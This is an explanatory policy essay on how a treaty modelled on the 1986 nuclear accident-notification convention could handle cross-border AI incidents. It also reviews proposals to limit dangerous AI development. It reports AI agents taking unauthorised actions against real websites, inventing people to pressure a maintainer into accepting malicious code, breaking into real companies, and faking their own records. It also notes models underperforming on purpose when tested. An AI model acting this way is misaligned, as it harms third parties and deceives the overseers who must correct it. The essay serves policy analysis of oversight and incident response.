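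The European Community adopted the Swiss rule in December 1987, in a binding decision requiring each member state to tell the others whenever it takes widespread measures to protect its population from radiation. A government cannot easily hide that it has closed schools or banned milk, but an AI company that had to report every emergency shutdown might hesitate to order one.

The best trigger is probably a control incident that affects, or could affect, computers in another country. That would have covered the Medicare breach and left ordinary crime to the police. But only the operator knows what the agent's instructions were, so the trigger would depend on the operator admitting what had happened.

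Reporting near misses could be voluntary, as it is for the "other nuclear accidents" in article 3. In July 2026, agents that the British AI Security Institute was testing took unauthorised actions against real websites and people in 10 of 122 runs. One tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented people to pressure the project's maintainer, who refused. The institute found no resulting harm, but other laboratories could use reports of such incidents to make their own tests safer. Eurasia Review argues that countries could agree on what these reports should contain even if their AI laws differ.

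#### Who would report, and to whom

As in the nuclear convention, the duty to report would fall on states, which would need reports from their companies, but one accident may involve several companies. In May 2026 Google's Gemini model broke into three real companies while a testing firm, Irregular, was running it. The target was supposed to be fictional but shared its name with a real company, and the test environment had been left connected to the internet. Mondaq's *The Attacker Is The AI Now* asks "Who owes notice to whom?" A treaty could require both the developer and the tester to report to their governments, and accept some duplicate reports.

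Article 2 requires the state to notify the countries that an accident has affected or may affect. Weather forecasts help identify which countries fallout may reach. The nearest equivalent for an AI agent is a record of the computers it has contacted, which doesn't help predict where it will go next. Notifying every member would be simpler.

AI has no counterpart to the IAEA to pass on notices, but the treaty could work without one at first. Article 2 already lets a state notify others directly, and article 7 requires each state to have a contact point that is always available. Many countries have national computer emergency teams that could serve as contact points. *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident*, from the Foundation for American Innovation, traces the first of these teams to the Morris worm of November 1988, a graduate student's experiment that got out of hand and spread across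 the early internet. Within weeks the US Defense Department paid for a permanent response team at Carnegie Mellon University, and other countries later copied it.

#### What the report would contain, and how soon

Article 5 lists what a state must disclose after the first notice. Much of the list has an obvious equivalent.

| The nuclear convention asks for | An AI treaty could ask for |
|---|---|
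| Time, location and nature of the accident | When the system acted, from which computers, and what it did |
| The facility involved | The model, the harness and the company running them |
| The assumed or established cause | The instructions the system had, and why it seems to have departed from them |
| Quantity and composition of the release | Systems entered, passwords and data taken, copies of the agent still running |
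| Weather conditions | Nothing equivalent |
| Radiation measurements | Logs from the developer and the victims |
| Protective measures taken | Shutdowns, cancelled passwords, repaired software |
| Predicted behaviour of the release | A guess at best |

The timing rules transfer well to AI incidents. A state must give the first notice "forthwith", then supply the details it has and add more as it learns them. It may report an assumed cause. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) reports that OpenAI has since admitted it should have shared its preliminary findings about the Medicare breach sooner.

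The confidentiality rule would need more work. Article 5 lets a state supply information in confidence, which is enough for radiation data because nobody can use a caesium reading to cause another accident. But a report on an AI attack may describe an unrepaired software flaw that a foreign intelligence service could exploit. The treaty would have to let states withhold technical details until the software's maker had fixed the flaw. It should still require states to name the affected systems at once, so that the owners can disconnect them.

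#### Military systems

The 1986 drafters left the reporting of nuclear weapons accidents voluntary, and AI negotiators would almost certainly have to exempt military systems too. The exemption would be harder to define for AI, because an army and an insurance company may use the same model, whereas a bomb is easy to distinguish from a power station. A government could claim the exemption for nearly any model on the grounds that its armed forces had a licence for it.

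A state caught breaking into another's computers could also abuse a treaty on AI accidents by reporting the intrusion as an accident. This kind of abuse made no sense for radiation, because many governments hack each other but none would pollute its neighbours with caesium to spy on them. Zilan Qian, who studies Chinese AI policy at the think tank GovAI, told Channel 4 News' *Comparing 2026 AI race to 1962 Cuban Missile Crisis* (2026) that the United States and China need a channel for convincing each other that such an attack was not intentional. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University in Beijing described the doubt the other side would feel: "Is it really something wrong with the AI model or some deliberate action?"

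To remove that doubt, the state would have to back its notice with records the victim could compare with its own, but the Hugging Face investigators found that some of the agents' records contained fakes. Even so, a prompt report would be more believable than an excuse offered after the victim had identified the attacker.

### A French company and a data centre in the Gulf

The magazine *Foreign Policy* proposed a treaty of this kind in September 2026, and the Iranian news agency Mehr News published a summary. The treaty would create a channel between governments, AI developers and the companies that rent out computing power. After a serious cross-border incident, these companies could be obliged to appoint someone to manage it and to give the victims technical information.

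In the article's example, an AI agent attacks a French company while the model runs in data centres in the Persian Gulf. The company knows only that a powerful intruder has come through somebody else's computers. The French government must quickly decide whether it is facing criminals, a test that has got out of control or a foreign intelligence service. A wrong guess could lead to sanctions, export restrictions or a retaliatory cyberattack. It would be easy to suspect a foreign intelligence service. According to Berlinski in *The Thought*, the Hugging Face attack was so sophisticated that many experts at first suspected a foreign government.

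The summary gives no timetable, but the delays in the Hugging Face case suggest one. The table assumes that an American developer was testing the agent and has not noticed its escape, that the French company discovers the attack after twelve hours, and that everyone is honest. The last column adds a rule, absent from the 1986 convention, that states must answer a victim's enquiry within a day.

| Time since the attack began | No treaty | Copy of the 1986 convention | Copy with a duty to answer enquiries |
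|---|---|---|---|
| 12 hours | The company tells the French cybersecurity agency that the attack came from rented computers in the Gulf. | The same | The same |
| 18 hours | The data centre refuses to name its customer to a foreign agency. | The same | The French contact point sends the computers' addresses and the times of the attack to its Gulf counterpart. |
| 36 hours | Officials in Paris debate who is behind it. | The same | The data centre identifies the developer to its own government, which tells France and the United States. |
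| 48 hours | French police prepare a formal request for legal help. | The same | The developer finds the agent in its records and stops it. The US government formally notifies France. |
| 4 days | Newspapers report that a foreign state is suspected. | The same | France receives a list of stolen passwords and affected systems. |
| 9 days | The developer discovers its role and decides whether to admit it. | The developer discovers its role, and the US government must notify France at once. | French investigators compare the developer's records with the victim's. |

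An exact copy of the 1986 convention would hardly help for nine days, because the convention assumes that the state where an accident happened knows about it. That was reasonable for reactors, but OpenAI did not know in July that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. Article 6 lets an affected state ask questions only after it has received a notice. The convention did not oblige governments to investigate when the IAEA asked them about the ruthenium cloud in 2017.

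The data centre's operator would provide the most useful early answer, because it knows who is paying for the computers. Including the providers of computing power is therefore the most valuable part of the proposal. To get an answer, however, France would have to show a foreign government what it had discovered, and if that government was behind the attack, it would learn how close the investigators were. A dishonest answer would also be hard to disprove. But if the truth came out later, France would have a written statement showing that the government had broken the treaty, which would be more than Lithuania obtained after the ruthenium cloud.

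### National laws as draft text

Several jurisdictions require AI companies to report accidents or soon will. Negotiators in a hurry could borrow from these laws, much as the 1986 drafters relied on the IAEA's guidelines.

| Rule | What a company must report | Deadline | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | "Serious incidents" involving the most powerful general-purpose models, such as deaths, disruption of critical infrastructure or serious damage to property | "Without undue delay" | The EU's AI Office |
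| EU code of practice, which companies sign voluntarily | The same, and serious cybersecurity breaches | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for cybersecurity, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | The EU's AI Office |
| California's SB 53 | "Critical safety incidents", mainly deaths or injuries after a model is stolen or escapes control, and harm from a catastrophic risk | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | The state's emergency services office; for imminent danger, a suitable public authority |
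| New York's RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315, both from the beginning of 2027 | Essentially the same as in California | 72 hours | State authorities |

The deadlines are good enough to copy. The EU code's sliding scale makes particular sense, since other countries need to hear about a failing power grid sooner than about damaged property. But every deadline starts when the company learns of the incident, so a company that doesn't monitor its agents may legally report very late. OpenAI had evidence of the Medicare breach in its records from June but didn't find it until August. A treaty would also need to oblige states to make companies monitor their agents.

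The definitions would be a poor basis for a treaty. Fischer and Presta write that none of the breakouts so far has clearly met the threshold in the state laws. It is also unclear whether EU law required OpenAI to report the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI did report it to the AI Office, which found the report insufficient and opened an investigation. The European Commission's guidance counts cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents, but it isn't binding. Older European data protection rules cover part of the gap by requiring companies to report most breaches of personal data within 72 hours. In September, Mondaq described the first such report to a major European regulator, in Madrid, about an attack allegedly carried out by an AI agent. Those rules don't apply if an agent breaks in but takes no personal data.

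The state laws also direct reports to officials in Sacramento or Albany, who have no responsibility for foreign affairs. No US federal law clearly requires companies to report breakouts. If the US government signed a notification treaty now, it would be promising to pass on information it had no general right to receive.

### Limits on building dangerous systems

Reporting would not have prevented any of the 2026 accidents. People who fear that a future AI system could permanently escape control want governments to limit development itself. Two proposals for doing this are detailed enough to discuss.

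#### The draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute

In 2025 researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian organisation that considers superintelligence likely to kill everyone, wrote a complete draft agreement. Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds human abilities. Under the draft, the United States and China would lead a coalition to prevent anyone from building superintelligence until it could be done safely. People could keep using today's models.

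The draft would ban AI training runs that use more than 10^24 arithmetic operations, and states would have to declare and monitor runs above 10^22. By outside estimates, training GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, took about 2 × 10^25 operations, twenty times the limit, so the leading companies would have to stop training new models of the kind they sell.

Compliance would depend on tracking the specialised chips used for training. Any cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost roughly half a million dollars in 2025, would have to be in a facility that inspectors could monitor. Sixteen H100s would have to run continuously for a year or two to perform 10^24 operations, so it would be hard to train a forbidden model on a smaller, hidden cluster. As a last resort, members could use force to disable the equipment of a state that was about to build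 superintelligence.

Limiting the number of operations is not enough, because researchers keep finding ways to achieve the same result with fewer. In 2024, the research institute Epoch AI estimated that the number of operations needed to reach a given level of performance had been halving about every eight months. If that continued for three years, a company could build a model like GPT-4 without breaking the limit. The MIRI draft therefore also bans research that would bring superintelligence closer or make the agreement harder to verify.

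The research ban is probably the weakest part. Inspectors can count chips, but the first tests of a new training method may need only a few people and modest computers. The draft relies on legal prohibitions and several overlapping checks, and its designers admit that advances in AI could make it less effective. They also acknowledge that the political will does not exist yet.

The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American defence think tank, objects more generally that arms control works by counting weapons and capping their number, while AI is a general-purpose technology in which countries compete over "compute, fabs, talent". It adds that China is behind in several critical areas and would gain from slowing everyone else down. The first argument is only partly convincing, because computing power and chip factories can be counted, and the MIRI draft would count chips. However,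 inspectors would also have to find out what each chip was doing, which is unnecessary with missiles.

The argument about China will be harder to answer in Washington. The United States would lose more from an equal ban, because its advantage is worth more than China's hope of catching up. Chinese officials could complain, conversely, that American companies would keep models already better than China's.

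#### The Conditional AI Safety Treaty

Otto Barten of the Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch organisation, has proposed a treaty in which states would promise now to halt dangerous training within their borders if AI came too close to escaping human control. It would not stop anybody today. In a 2025 paper, Barten, Rebecca Scholefield and Samuel Martin set out how it could work. Companies training models above a certain number of operations would have to accept audits of the models, their security against theft and their management. The network of AI safety institutes would supervise the audits and could order a pause if it considered the risk unacceptable.

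The attraction is that governments would sign before they knew whether the pause would ever hurt them. Similarly, members of the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer can speed up agreed cuts in the chemicals it covers by a two-thirds vote if scientific assessments show the need, and the decision binds all members without a new ratification. But the chemical manufacturers had substitutes to sell, while an AI company that had to stop training would have nothing to sell in place of its next model.

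The trigger is the main problem, as it was with reporting. The institutes would have to recognise that a model was close to escaping control, and The Option Space notes that some models deliberately perform worse when they are being tested. The treaty would also need a rule for settling disagreements, for example if the British institute called for a pause and the American one objected. China does not belong to the network. The pause would also be required when the leading company was closest to a decisive advantage, so its government would have the strongest reason to argue that the threshold had not been reached.

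### Whether a ready text would be enough

Chatham House wants draft agreements ready before a crisis. Governments already have about as much material for a reporting treaty as the drafters of the 1986 convention had. They could draw on the EU code's deadlines, the American definition of a control incident and the 1986 convention itself. Officials in Washington and Beijing are also working on an incident channel. After a disaster, a short treaty could plausibly be ready for signature within months.

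Soviet officials had helped to write the 1986 guidelines, but no Chinese officials helped to write the EU code or the American guidance. The experts might therefore spend weeks on definitions that their predecessors had settled in advance.

The best test for limits on development is the effort to give the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention an inspection system. After six years of negotiation, the chairman circulated a complete text of about 210 pages in the spring of 2001. The US government rejected it in July, arguing that inspections would not catch cheats and would endanger the secrets of American companies and of its own biological defence programme. That autumn, letters containing anthrax, sent to American politicians and journalists, killed five people. In December the United States proposed ending the negotiations altogether, even though a text was ready and the country had just suffered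 a biological attack.

It rejected the text because it did not want the inspections, so better drafting would not have helped. The MIRI draft would meet the same objection from governments whose companies consider their training methods their most valuable secrets. The Conditional AI Safety Treaty might get further, because while the public was frightened, ministers could adopt the promise to pause and decide later what would trigger it. Governments did something similar when they adopted the pandemic agreement, which no country can sign until they settle its annex.

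Governments have agreed on limits quickly when they could check compliance without entering each other's territory. The 1963 treaty on nuclear testing banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which other countries could detect from a distance. It left out underground tests because the United States and the Soviet Union could not agree on the number of inspections. AI training is more like an underground test, because satellites can find a large data centre but can't show whether its computers are training a new model or answering customers' questions.
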